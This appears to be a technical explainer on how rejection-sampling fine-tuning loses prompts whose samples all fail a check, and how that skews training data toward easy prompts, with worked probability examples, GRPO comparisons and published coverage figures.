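# Prompts With No Surviving Samples and the Skew of Rejection-Filtered Training Sets

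## How a prompt falls out of rejection-filtered training data

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a large language model on responses that a model has already produced, so nobody has to write solutions by hand. Engineers collect several responses to each of many prompts, discard those that fail some test, and train on the rest. When every response to a prompt fails, the prompt disappears from the training data. The lost prompts are mostly ones that the model handles badly or for which the test is too strict, so the data skew toward prompts that the model can already answer in a way that passes the test.

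A prompt is any input to which the model responds, such as a question or task. The model generates text partly at random, so running it K times on one prompt gives K responses, called samples, which usually differ. A check is any pass-or-fail test of a sample, such as comparing its final answer with a stored correct one (the reference answer), running its code against unit tests, looking for a required format, or using a second model to grade it. A sample that passes every check is a survivor. The acceptance rate of a prompt x, written p(x), is the probability that a single sample for it survives.

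Here is an invented example with four prompts and K = 4, where the check compares final answers.

| Prompt | Reference answer | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. What is 7 × 8? | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 4 |
| B. What is 15% of 80? | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1.2 | 12 | 3 |
| C. How many primes lie between 10 and 30? | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| D. What is the sum of the digits of 2 to the power 20? | 31 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 27 | 0 |

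Eight of the sixteen samples survive. Each prompt made up a quarter of the original list, but A now accounts for half of the training examples, B for three eighths, C for one eighth, and D, a zero-survivor prompt, for none. Coverage, the share of prompts with at least one survivor, is three quarters.

Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters to make each surviving response more probable given its prompt. Training minimises a sum over prompt–response pairs, none of which includes D. Training on A, B and C may still make the model better or worse at D, but no term in the sum depends on its responses to D. Engineers can then sample from the new model, filter and train again, and each such cycle is called a round.

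The check in the table tests only the final number. If C's single survivor counted 21 as a prime and left out 29, it would still get 6. That would be a lucky pass, a response that passes even though its reasoning is wrong.

### Where the method comes from

The loop of sampling, improving and retraining predates its use on language models. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play the board game Hex with a procedure they called expert iteration. A slow tree search finds a good move for each position sampled from the network's play, the network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network guides the next search. The search supplies a target for every sampled position, so none drops out of the training data.

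Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, cited expert iteration as an inspiration and applied its loop to written reasoning, replacing the search with a check on the final answer. The check could reject responses but not improve them, and the loop eventually stopped solving new training problems, so they showed the model the correct answer. The name rejection-sampling fine-tuning (hereafter rejection fine-tuning) comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They drew 100 samples for each training question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and dropped those with wrong answers or wrong calculations. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, proposed reward-ranked fine-tuning, in which a reward model, trained on human preferences to score responses, picks the best of K responses.

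The method is still in use. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents that act in the physical world, describes a rejection fine-tuning stage between two stages of reinforcement learning. Four candidates were sampled per query, and about a million examples remained after filtering.

### Ranking and gating

The rule for selecting responses determines whether a prompt can drop out of the training data. Yuan and colleagues keep only responses that pass a filter, so a prompt can end up with none. Dong and colleagues rank the K responses to each prompt and keep the top one whatever its score, so every prompt keeps exactly one.

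Ranking covers every prompt, but it lets in lower-quality samples. For prompt D, it would add one of four wrong sums to the training set and treat it the same as "56".

Ranking also protects a prompt only when its responses are compared just with each other. Ranking responses across prompts in effect sets a score threshold that varies with the data, and a prompt is dropped if all its responses fall below it. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses each in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Taking the best response per prompt gives every prompt one place. Taking the best five of all twenty gives the third prompt two places and the fifth prompt none, because the fifth prompt's best response scores 0.6 and the weakest selected response scores 0.7.

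Dong and colleagues describe a more drastic version that samples one response per prompt and keeps only the top 1/K of the batch. At K = 4, this always discards three quarters of the prompts. They mostly avoided this method because their reward model learned from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so its scores can't be meaningfully compared across prompts. They note that the method makes better use of each sample when scores are comparable.

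A pipeline that ranks samples can also end up filtering them out. In an early run, Dong and colleagues found that the reward model gave higher scores to responses with emoji and hash signs, and that the trained model soon used both throughout its output. They fixed this by cleaning or deleting such samples, and deletion can again leave a prompt with no samples.

Several pipelines from 2026 filter responses first and then rank the survivors. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), on training a model to recover the evidence behind a verdict, rejects every response whose verdict disagrees with the record, then picks the survivor best grounded in the source, as measured by a score. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on weather reporting, keeps a response only if it earns full credit for the answer, calls the required tool, has no infrastructure failure, uses a valid answer format, and includes the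 required tags in every turn. It then trains on at most two survivors per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), on reordering lists of recommended items, skips the ranking and keeps the first of eight responses that passes.

In all of these, the gate determines whether a prompt stays, and the later step only determines which of its responses is used. The cap repairs part of the skew. With at most one surviving response per prompt, A, B and C would each supply a third of the examples in the table above, but D would still supply none.

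Because the filters have so many conditions, a prompt can also lose all its samples without being hard. Zephyrus-R1 counts a server crash as a failure, just like a wrong answer, and the recommendation pipeline does the same with a response that exceeds the length limit.

### What a pipeline can do when nothing passes

A prompt with no correct samples drops out of the training data by default. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines rejection filtering as keeping the samples with correct final answers and discarding the rest. In *Aryabhata*, Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) drew four samples for each of about 130,000 questions in the style of the Joint Entrance Examination, an Indian engineering entrance test. None of the samples was correct for 31,470 questions (24%). The 67,247 questions with four correct samples supplied 80% of all surviving samples, a share the team reduced by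 training on only a tenth of those questions. The team left the questions with no correct sample out of fine-tuning and used them in a later stage of reinforcement learning.

Some engineers deliberately drop prompts when too few samples pass or too few fail. The filter in *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps a prompt only if at least two of its samples pass and at least two fail. With four samples per prompt, exactly two must pass, and none of the four prompts in the table would qualify.

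A second option is to keep the best failure, as ranking does. This needs a graded score, since a pass-or-fail check doesn't show which of four failures is the least bad. The same problem comes up when a model is in use. *LATTS* (2025) describes a method that checks a model's reasoning step by step as it answers. When every candidate for the next step fails, one of its fallbacks is to continue with the highest-scoring one. A poor fallback there spoils only one answer, while a failure kept in a training set becomes an example for the model to imitate.

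The pipeline can instead use a response from another source. Yuan and colleagues added their surviving samples to the original human-written solutions, so a question with no surviving samples still had one worked solution in the data. This approach requires a full solution for every prompt, because a bare reference answer, such as a digit sum of 31, does not show the model how to reach it. A stock response such as "I don't know", which LATTS lists among its fallbacks, is available for any prompt, but training on it teaches the model to give up on prompts it cannot yet solve. That is appropriate for an unanswerable question, but it loses a useful training example when a few more samples would have produced a correct answer.

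The remaining option is to sample again. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* first takes one response per training example from each of two models, which covers 86.2% of the examples. It then draws further samples, 32 from one model and 8 from the other, only for the examples that failed, which raises coverage to 96.5%. It drops the 253 examples that are still uncovered. Most retry schemes likewise leave a smaller set of failures that still has to be dealt with.

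### The same gap in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own samples, but it uses the failures too: it makes responses with high reward more probable and those with low reward less probable. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt it draws a group of G responses, scores them, and gives each one an advantage:

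advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The sign of the advantage determines whether training pushes a response's probability up or down, and its size determines how hard. In the table, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, prompt C has rewards 0, 1, 0, 0, with average 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Prompt D has four zeros, so every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and none of D's responses is pushed up or down. The standard deviation is also zero, and code normally adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it. An all-failed group like D is the counterpart of a zero-survivor prompt in rejection filtering.

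Under GRPO, the advantage is also zero when every response succeeds, as with prompt A's four ones. Prompt D therefore contributes nothing under either method, while A dominates rejection fine-tuning but contributes nothing under GRPO. With pass-or-fail rewards and k correct responses out of G, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight of a prompt's update as √(k(G − k))/G. This weight is zero when all responses fail or all succeed, and largest when half succeed.

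Changing the reward scale does not help, because the group average moves with it. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0, but a group of equal −1s still has zero advantage. DAPO therefore drops groups that all pass or all fail and keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead proposes using +1 and −1 directly as advantages, without subtracting the group average. An all-failed group then pushes the model away from its failed responses, and the paper proves that on average this raises the chance that at least one of G samples passes, although the model still has no correct response to move toward.

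When every response in a group fails, GRPO's KL term still has an effect. This term, part of the original algorithm, penalizes drift from a reference model and does not depend on reward. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that when the check is a safety score, a group of equally unsafe responses gets no correction from the reward, only this pull toward the reference model. The paper offers this as an explanation for GRPO's behaviour on a set of 30 prompts, but the explanation is a conjecture because the paper did not report how many groups were unanimous, with every response receiving the same score. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) puts the share of unanimous groups at 85% at the worst point of training.

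Sending failed prompts on to reinforcement learning, as Rastogi and colleagues did with their 31,470 questions, therefore does not guarantee that the model learns from them. Their second stage also scored responses against the group average. To compensate, they started with groups of 8 and doubled the size, up to 64, when the average reward fell below set thresholds. A question that fails all 64 times still produces no update, and they also filtered out problems whose success rate stayed too low, so some of the 31,470 probably dropped out again.

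## Acceptance rates and the chance that a prompt survives

Rejection filtering skews the training data in two ways: it removes some prompts altogether, and it repeats the remaining ones unequally. A prompt's acceptance rate p controls both. Suppose that each of its K samples passes with probability p, independently of the others. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and the prompt therefore keeps at least one survivor with probability

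survival = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Researchers who give models repeated attempts at a problem call a prompt's chance of surviving pass@k, as in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025). Its average over all prompts is the expected coverage.

The repetition follows a simpler rule. K samples that each pass with probability p give K × p survivors on average. K is the same for every prompt, so it cancels, and a prompt's expected share of the data is its own p divided by the sum of p over all prompts. Drawing more samples leaves fewer prompts with no survivor, but it does not reduce the repetition.

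Suppose three equal groups of prompts have acceptance rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02, and we draw K = 8 samples for each prompt.

| Group | p | Survival | Survivors per prompt | Survivors per prompt that stays | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | about 100% | 7.2 | 7.2 | 74% |
| Middle | 0.3 | 94% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 25% |
| Hard | 0.02 | 15% | 0.16 | 1.07 | 2% |

The easy and middle groups keep nearly all their prompts, so the threefold gap between them comes almost entirely from the number of surviving samples per prompt. The hard group has 45 times fewer examples than the easy group because it keeps 6.7 times fewer prompts and each of those has 6.7 times fewer surviving samples. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the bias toward easy questions in synthetic mathematics datasets to this mechanism, in which engineers draw the same number of raw responses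 for questions with very different chances of a correct one.

Long tasks can easily have acceptance rates as low as 0.02. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) models such a task as a chain of H steps, where the model must pick the right action at every step and has probability ε of doing so each time, which gives an acceptance rate of ε^H. Over 20 steps, a model that is right 90% of the time per step has an acceptance rate of 0.12, and eight samples give it a 65% chance of at least one success. At 80% per step, the acceptance rate is 0.012 and the chance falls to 9%, so the first success would take about eleven groups of eight samples on average.

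### Several checks at once

A second check that passes half of all samples, independently of the first check and of the prompt, halves the acceptance rates to 0.45, 0.15 and 0.01. The shares stay at 74%, 25% and 2% because the factor of one half cancels out, but survival falls to 99%, 73% and 8%. A check unrelated to difficulty therefore still removes mostly harder prompts. An engineer who looked only at the mix of examples would see no change, although more than a quarter of the middle group is gone. Doubling K to 16 reverses nearly all of the loss, raising survival to 93% for the middle group and 15% for the hard one.

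Checks are rarely independent. The combined acceptance rate of two checks is the pass rate of the first times the pass rate of the second among samples that passed the first. The shares stay fixed only if that conditional rate is the same for every prompt. Suppose the extra check still passes half of each prompt's samples. If those samples overlap as much as possible with the ones the first check passes, the acceptance rates become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.02, so only the easy group loses samples and the skew shrinks a little. If they overlap as little as possible, the easy group's rate is 0.4 and the other two groups have no surviving samples.

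The more usual case is that both checks are imperfect tests of whether the response is right. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combine automatic graders under the common assumption that their verdicts are independent once it is settled whether the response is correct. If a response is correct with probability c, the chance that it passes two graders is then

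c × (product of their pass rates on correct responses) + (1 − c) × (product of their pass rates on wrong responses)

Suppose each grader passes 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, and the fraction of correct samples, c, is 0.9 for easy prompts, 0.3 for middle ones and 0.02 for hard ones. With one grader, the three groups make up 57%, 28% and 15% of the accepted samples. A second grader passes 88% of the remaining easy samples, 66% of the middle ones and only 26% of the hard ones, which changes the shares to 69%, 26% and 5%. At K = 8, the chance that a hard prompt keeps at least one sample drops from 85% to 37%. The second grader also makes the data cleaner, raising the correct fraction of accepted hard samples from 8% to 29%, because most of the hard samples it removes are wrong.

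### When acceptance rates vary

For a single prompt, a modest rise in the acceptance rate p makes it much less likely that every sample fails. *I-SDPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with self-distillation, puts the chance that all 16 samples fail at 18.5% for p = 0.1, 2.8% for p = 0.2 and 0.33% for p = 0.3. A dataset can lose more prompts than its average p suggests, because the expected fraction lost with K samples per prompt is the average of (1 − p)^K, which is always at least as large as (1 − p)^K at the average p. If half the prompts have p = 0.19 and half have p = 0.01, the mean is still 0.1, but 44% of prompts are expected to have no surviving sample out of 16.

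A standard way to describe varying acceptance rates is the Beta distribution, whose density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). A small a puts many prompts near zero, and a small b puts many near one. Averaging (1 − p)^K over it gives

share with no survivor = B(a, b + K) ÷ B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derives an equivalent expression for models that answer by repeated attempts. It can also be written as a product of K factors:

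b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + K − 1)/(a + b + K − 1)

With a = b = 1/2, most prompts are either very easy or very hard, and the expected share of prompts with no surviving samples is the product 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 and so on, with K factors. This share is 19.6% at K = 8 and 7.0% at K = 64. If every prompt had the average acceptance rate of one half, it would be 0.4% at K = 8.

Extra samples help so little because a prompt that has failed every time so far is likely to fail again, and each factor is the chance that it does. A prompt picked at random passes on its first sample half the time. Among prompts that have failed eight times, the next sample passes for one in 18, and among those that have failed 64 times, for one in 130. How many more samples are worth drawing depends partly on the compute they take and on how many pass by luck.

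For large K, the share of prompts with no survivor shrinks in proportion to K^(−a), so when a = 1/2, quadrupling K halves it. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same rate for any distribution whose density behaves like a multiple of p^(a − 1) near zero, so the rate depends only on the hardest prompts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove the converse under mild conditions, that a share falling as a power of K implies such a density. They also found that when Pythia language models attempted 128 competition mathematics problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as (1 − p)^K predicts, while the average over problems fell only as a power law.

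That result helps to settle a question that Levi left open. Levi could reproduce the published coverage curves for coding and mathematics tasks with a Beta distribution, but could also approximate them at large K by assuming that repeated samples become redundant, so that K samples count as fewer independent ones. If redundancy explained the shape of those curves, the curves for single problems should have flattened too. It is safe to assume that samples from a fixed model with a fixed prompt are independent, but not when later attempts build on earlier ones, as in self-reflection or code repair. Kazdan and colleagues exclude those methods from their model.

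Levi's fits suggest realistic values of about 0.35 for a and between 2 and 20 for b, in the notation used here. With a = 0.35 and b = 5, the average acceptance rate is 6.5%, and 71% of prompts have no survivor at K = 8, while 39% have none at K = 64. The fitted curves also include a ceiling on coverage, and prompts above it have no survivor at any K.

Predicting the loss for a particular dataset requires a and b, and the observed pass rates are a poor guide to them because a prompt with p = 0.02 has zero passes in eight samples 85% of the time. Kazdan and colleagues instead choose the a and b that make the observed success counts most probable, then use the formula to extrapolate. Their predictions matched results from 10,000 samples per problem more closely than predictions from a power law fitted to the coverage curve did. The power law does worse partly because it holds only at large K.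 For a = 0.35 and b = 5, it predicts a loss of 83% at K = 8, while the formula gives 71%.

### What the filter optimises

The shares in the worked example also determine which goal the training pursues. A model's parameters move along a gradient, the direction that increases some quantity fastest. For a given prompt, let g be the average, over its passing responses, of the direction that raises the log-probability of the response. Since p is the sum of the probabilities of all passing responses, and the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, two identities follow:

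gradient of p = p × g

gradient of log p = g

Maximising expected reward, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, means maximising the average of p, which weights each prompt's g by its acceptance rate. Maximising the average of log p instead weights every prompt's g equally. Rejection fine-tuning on all survivors adds about K × p copies of g per prompt, so it starts out maximising expected reward, and the 74%, 25% and 2% are the weights under that objective. This equivalence is exact only at the parameters that produced the samples, and it becomes less accurate as training continues on the same data.

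In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) derive a similar procedure from the other objective, the log-probability of success, using expectation-maximisation. This method alternates between an expectation step, which turns the model's distribution over responses into the distribution of successful ones, and a maximisation step, which fits the model to that distribution. Dividing by p makes the successful responses' probabilities sum to one for each prompt, which gives every prompt equal weight. Their training objective leaves out this division. For a single prompt, omitting it changes only a constant factor, but across many prompts it brings back the weighting by p. In their experiments, they drew 32 samples per mathematics problem and 64 per coding problem. Easy problems had far more correct solutions, so they kept at most 10 per problem.

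Prompts can be weighted equally if the number of samples per prompt can vary. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that sampling each prompt until it has a fixed number of correct responses and training on those follows the gradient of log p exactly. One of Tong and colleagues' two strategies similarly samples each question until it has 40 correct responses, but stops after a maximum number of attempts.

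With a fixed K, the closest an engineer can get is to average the survivors within each prompt and skip prompts that have none. Given at least one survivor, the average equals g in expectation. A prompt has at least one survivor with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so that probability is the weight on g. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proves that this procedure maximises a shortened version of log p, which sums the survival probabilities at 1, 2, 3 and up to K samples, each divided by its number of samples. The infinite sum would give log p up to a constant. The two differ most near p = 0, where log p falls without limit but the shortened sum falls only to 0. At K = 8, a prompt that goes from never solved to always solved adds just 2.7 to the shortened sum.

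When all K samples fail, neither version of the filter leaves a survivor to train on. If the objective is expected reward, this adds noise but no bias. The hard prompt in the worked example has no survivors 85% of the time and 1.07 on average otherwise, so its overall average is 0.16, exactly K × p. If the objective is log p, the missing update causes a systematic error, because the prompt should contribute a full g every time but contributes 0.15 g on average. Davis and Recht add that no version of the algorithm can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

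### What a cap corrects

Capping the survivors per prompt moves the data from expected reward toward log p. At a cap of one, a prompt contributes the same in expectation as with within-prompt averaging, but with more noise, since it relies on one response instead of several. The shares in the worked example change as follows.

| Rule | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all survivors | 74% | 25% | 2% |
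| Keep at most two per prompt | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Keep at most one per prompt | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Equal weight, as for log p | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The cap removes repetition, which caused most of the gap between the easy and middle groups. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from the 85% of hard prompts with no survivor. A loose cap removes less repetition, and the cap of 10 out of 32 samples that Singh and colleagues used for mathematics mainly limits problems with p above about 0.3. Below that, contributions still grow in proportion to p, so a problem with p = 0.02 supplies 0.64 examples on average, while an easy one supplies 10.

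In the example, multiplying the weight of each surviving hard prompt by 6.7 would give the group its full third, but a few prompts that happened to have a survivor would stand in for all the others. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, consider this correction for a reinforcement learning version of the same estimator and reject it. Dividing by the survival factor κ doesn't change the chance of an empty group, and it multiplies the variance of the update by 1/κ², which is about 45 for the hard group.

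Prompts cannot be weighted equally using only the number of their K samples that passed. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) shows that with any such weighting, the expected weight on the gradient of p, the probability that a sample passes, is a polynomial in p. Equal weighting needs 1/p, which no polynomial can match because 1/p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

It is less clear whether equal weighting is worth pursuing. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other objective to plain expected reward. A model flexible enough to solve every prompt would reach the same optimum under all of these objectives, and they expect the best choice to depend on the task. Zheng argues that extra weight on hard prompts can slow progress over a limited training run if the model's success on those prompts responds weakly to training or the updates from them are noisy, but the argument rests on derivations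 and a stylised example.

The experiments by Tajwar and colleagues support using the logarithm. They compared within-prompt averaging with GRPO, which for small p weights the gradient of p by about 1/√p, less than the 1/p of the logarithm. A small model trained for 50 epochs on GSM8K reached its best single-sample accuracy after about 10 epochs under GRPO. Under within-prompt averaging, accuracy rose more slowly but passed GRPO's at about 30 epochs and kept improving. With larger models and 16 samples per prompt, within-prompt averaging also produced at least one correct response for more of the training prompts throughout training. These reinforcement learning runs drew new samples at every step, so a prompt that failed once could pass later, whereas a single round of rejection fine-tuning does not resample failed prompts.

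## How many hard problems are lost in practice

Published coverage figures range from 28% to more than 99%. Most of that spread comes from how hard the prompts are for the model answering them. The number of samples and the limit on response length account for some of the rest.

### Competition mathematics, level by level

The best-known measurement concerns MetaMathQA, a widely used set of math examples that GPT-3.5 wrote. Tong and colleagues examined the part that adds new responses to the training questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems that people graded from Level 1 (easiest) to Level 5 (hardest). They found no new response for 51.1% of the Level 5 questions. Level 5 is the largest group, with at least a fifth of the original questions, but it accounts for only 10.5% of the responses.

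They also published coverage by level for other datasets:

| Level | MetaMathQA (GPT-3.5) | ToRA (GPT-4) | Equal sampling (DeepSeekMath-7B-RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 91.6% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 86.5% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| 5 | 48.9% | 68.0% | 62.9% |

For ToRA, GPT-4 tried each question once and then ten more times if it had failed. The last column shows a baseline that draws the same number of responses to every question from a small model trained for mathematics. Overall coverage is 83.1% for ToRA and 84.9% for the baseline. ToRA covers five points more of Level 5, but the baseline covers more of every other level. The published total for MetaMathQA, 82.8%, is inconsistent with its rates for the five levels, which can't average more than 81.8% because Level 5 is the largest group. Its Level 5 rate agrees with the 51.1%.

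Much of the loss at Level 5 came from drawing too few samples. On a 500-question subset of the MATH test set, the baseline's model needed more than 100 samples per question to reach 90% coverage, and with enough samples its coverage passed 99%.

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, lost far fewer questions than MATH because few of its questions have an acceptance rate near zero. *OpenMathInstruct-1* (Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues, 2024) tested both sets with Mixtral, an open model. It covered 99.1% of GSM8K with 128 samples per question, but only 80.1% of MATH with 224.

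OpenMathInstruct-1 also tried a separate prompt for each of MATH's seven subjects, in case a single general prompt suited some of them badly, and drew 32 samples per problem with each. The number of distinct correct solutions rose from 177,000 to 191,000, but coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, stayed at 80.1%. Pooling these samples with those from the general prompt, almost 450 per problem, raised coverage to 85.1%. The finished dataset covers 99.9% of GSM8K and 93.0% of MATH, partly because some prompts included worked solutions with the intermediate numbers hidden. It has no solution for the remaining 522 MATH problems.

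### Harder prompts

Results are less lopsided on DeepMath, a newer collection of about 103,000 problems, than on MATH's Level 5. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct almost always solves about 40% of DeepMath's problems, almost always fails about 18%, and has mixed results on the remaining 42% or so. The 18% includes some problems that the model solves on rare attempts, so the share with no surviving sample is probably slightly smaller.

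Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, studied only hard problems. They took 6,200 DeepMath problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had missed when it always chose its most probable next token, and drew eight random samples for each. At least one sample was correct for 2,168 problems (35%). These recovered problems averaged 1.84 correct samples each, so the acceptance rate across all 6,200 problems was about 8%. If every problem had that same rate, eight samples would have recovered 49%. The 14-point shortfall arises because acceptance rates vary between problems.

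Formal geometry shows the gap between easy and hard prompts within one subject. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) gave a model each problem with a written list of the facts in its diagram, then checked its final number against the answer key. Qwen2.5-7B covered 89.9% of problems that need at most three proof steps with 16 samples. The hard set has 441 problems, including 406 that a specialised geometry solver had failed to solve. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B covered 25.7% of the hard set with one sample, 37.6% with two, 49.5% with four, 60.3% with eight and 68.9% with 16.

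The Beta distribution from the previous section matches the average acceptance rate of 24.2% and the coverage at 16 samples when a = 0.42 and b = 1.32. With these values, it gives coverage of 36%, 48% and 59% for two, four and eight samples, all within two points of the measured values. It predicts that 18% of the hard problems would still have no survivor after 64 samples.

Coverage measured by the answer key also includes problems where the model reached the right answer by luck. Yue and Qu took one response with a correct answer from each of 195 covered problems and asked GPT-5.4 whether the given facts supported its reasoning. It accepted 12. GPT-5.4 may have been too strict, since about 12% of its rejections depended on diagram details that the written facts don't specify, but human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. A problem can therefore count as covered even if it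 adds only flawed reasoning with a correct answer to the training set.

Losses are larger in programming. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports at least one passing solution for 98.9% of GSM8K training problems but only 35.9% of those in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems with unit tests. The CodeContests problems had about 125 distinct solutions each, of which 14 passed on average. The passing solutions were concentrated in the 35.9% of problems that had any, at about 39 each. If they had been spread evenly, almost every problem would have had at least one.

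Filtering removes the largest share of problems when tasks take many steps. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max made three attempts at each of about 3,000 tasks that involve operating scientific software from a command line. It solved 27.9% of them at least once. The 129 tasks it solved all three times are 4% of the total but account for 27% of the successful attempts kept for fine-tuning. The tasks cover 46 families of software, and the model solved no task in 20 of them.

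### What carries over to stronger models

The 51.1% figure is for GPT-3.5 on MATH and is a poor predictor for any other combination of model and prompts. Stronger models lose much less on the same prompts. *X-Coder* (2026) gave several models one attempt at each of its synthetic programming tasks. DeepSeek's R1-0528 passed every test on 23.7% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 28.2%, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, on 67.0%.

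A model's size may matter less than its generation. On the hard geometry set, Yue and Qu gained 2.8 points of coverage by replacing a 7-billion-parameter model with one twice as large from the same family. On 81 of those problems, the newer Qwen3-8B covered 80.2%, compared with 63.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 43.2% for Llama-3-8B. The sample is small, but a 37-point gap between models of similar size is unlikely to be due to chance.

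The loss persists because engineers respond to stronger models by choosing harder prompts. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), for example, first removed every problem that Qwen3-8B solved in any of four attempts, which left 815,300. It then required at least one success in a second set of attempts (the paper gives both five and six as the number), and 459,600 remained. The second filter removed 44% of the problems that the first had selected for being hard. This was deliberate, on the grounds that some of those problems were ambiguous or impossible.

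Evaluations of strong 2026 models show the same kind of gap, although nobody trained on the results. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, Opus never fully passed 7 of the tasks and Grok never fully passed 3. These counts are rough because there were only 25 tasks, and they are weak evidence of how much an ordinary training set would lose because benchmarks include hard tasks by design.

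The older figures are still useful because they show that coverage drops steeply on the hardest problems and that the average hides this. An engineer who wants a coverage figure for a particular model and set of prompts has to measure it directly.

### Length limits and format rules

Hard problems tend to need long responses, so a cap on response length tends to filter them out. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) has the most direct evidence. A base model solved 24% of a hard training set within 64 samples, and 44% when the limit was raised to 16,000 tokens per response (a token is a word or a piece of one). Almost half of the problems that were solvable at the higher limit had therefore looked unsolvable because responses were cut off. Early in the reinforcement learning that followed, whether a response finished accounted for 48% of the variation in reward among responses to the same prompt.

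A token limit does little harm when it is well above the length the task needs. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) applied shorter limits to 96,000 stored responses to arithmetic puzzles. With a limit of 256 tokens, the pass rate at the later of two training checkpoints was 28.2%, against 28.5% with no truncation. A limit of 128 tokens cut off many answers. This test takes almost no compute because it reuses old samples, but it can only show the effect of lowering a limit.

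Several of the figures above already include failures caused by truncation. Both DeepMath measurements used a limit of 4,096 tokens, and Aichberger and colleagues counted any response that didn't finish as a failure. Some of the problems that seem out of reach in these measurements may just need longer answers.

For agents, the number of steps is the equivalent of length. Across the 46 software families, the correlation between a family's pass rate and its median number of interactions was −0.65. Long tasks may offer more chances to go wrong, or failing agents may keep trying for longer, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

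There is less evidence on format rules. Toshniwal and colleagues stopped a solution at its first code error, allowed at most three blocks of code and deleted solutions with more than one boxed answer. All three rules probably affect hard problems more, since a longer solution has more chances to break a rule and a model that revises its answer may box both answers. That is an inference, though, and the rules could also be catching careless errors that are equally common at every difficulty level.

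### Measuring the skew in a pipeline

An audit needs the failed samples as well as the survivors, so the engineer first logs every sample with the result of each check. For each group of prompts, the engineer then compares its share of the prompts before filtering, its coverage, and its share of the training examples after filtering. The difference between the two shares is the total skew, and the engineer can use coverage to work out how much of it comes from prompts with no surviving samples rather than from repetition of the others.

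Coverage should be broken down by difficulty, topic and source. In the terminal dataset, you could not tell from the overall coverage of 27.9% that 20 software families were missing entirely. Sources also differ in test quality and answer format, so low coverage for one source may be due to a faulty check.

Difficulty is hard to measure. Few datasets have human difficulty grades, and Aichberger and colleagues caution that these grades may not match what a particular model finds hard. They estimated difficulty from 512 samples per problem but reused those samples to measure coverage, so coverage in their hardest group was zero by construction. Using one batch of samples to sort the prompts by difficulty and another to measure coverage avoids this problem.

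The number of prompts with exactly one survivor is also useful to record. If a prompt has one survivor among K samples, there is a 1/K chance that it was the last sample drawn, so dividing the number of such prompts by K estimates how many would have been lost without the last sample. The next sample will recover slightly fewer. In the hard geometry set, about 60 problems had one correct response out of 16, so the sixteenth sample added about four problems, just under 1% of the set.

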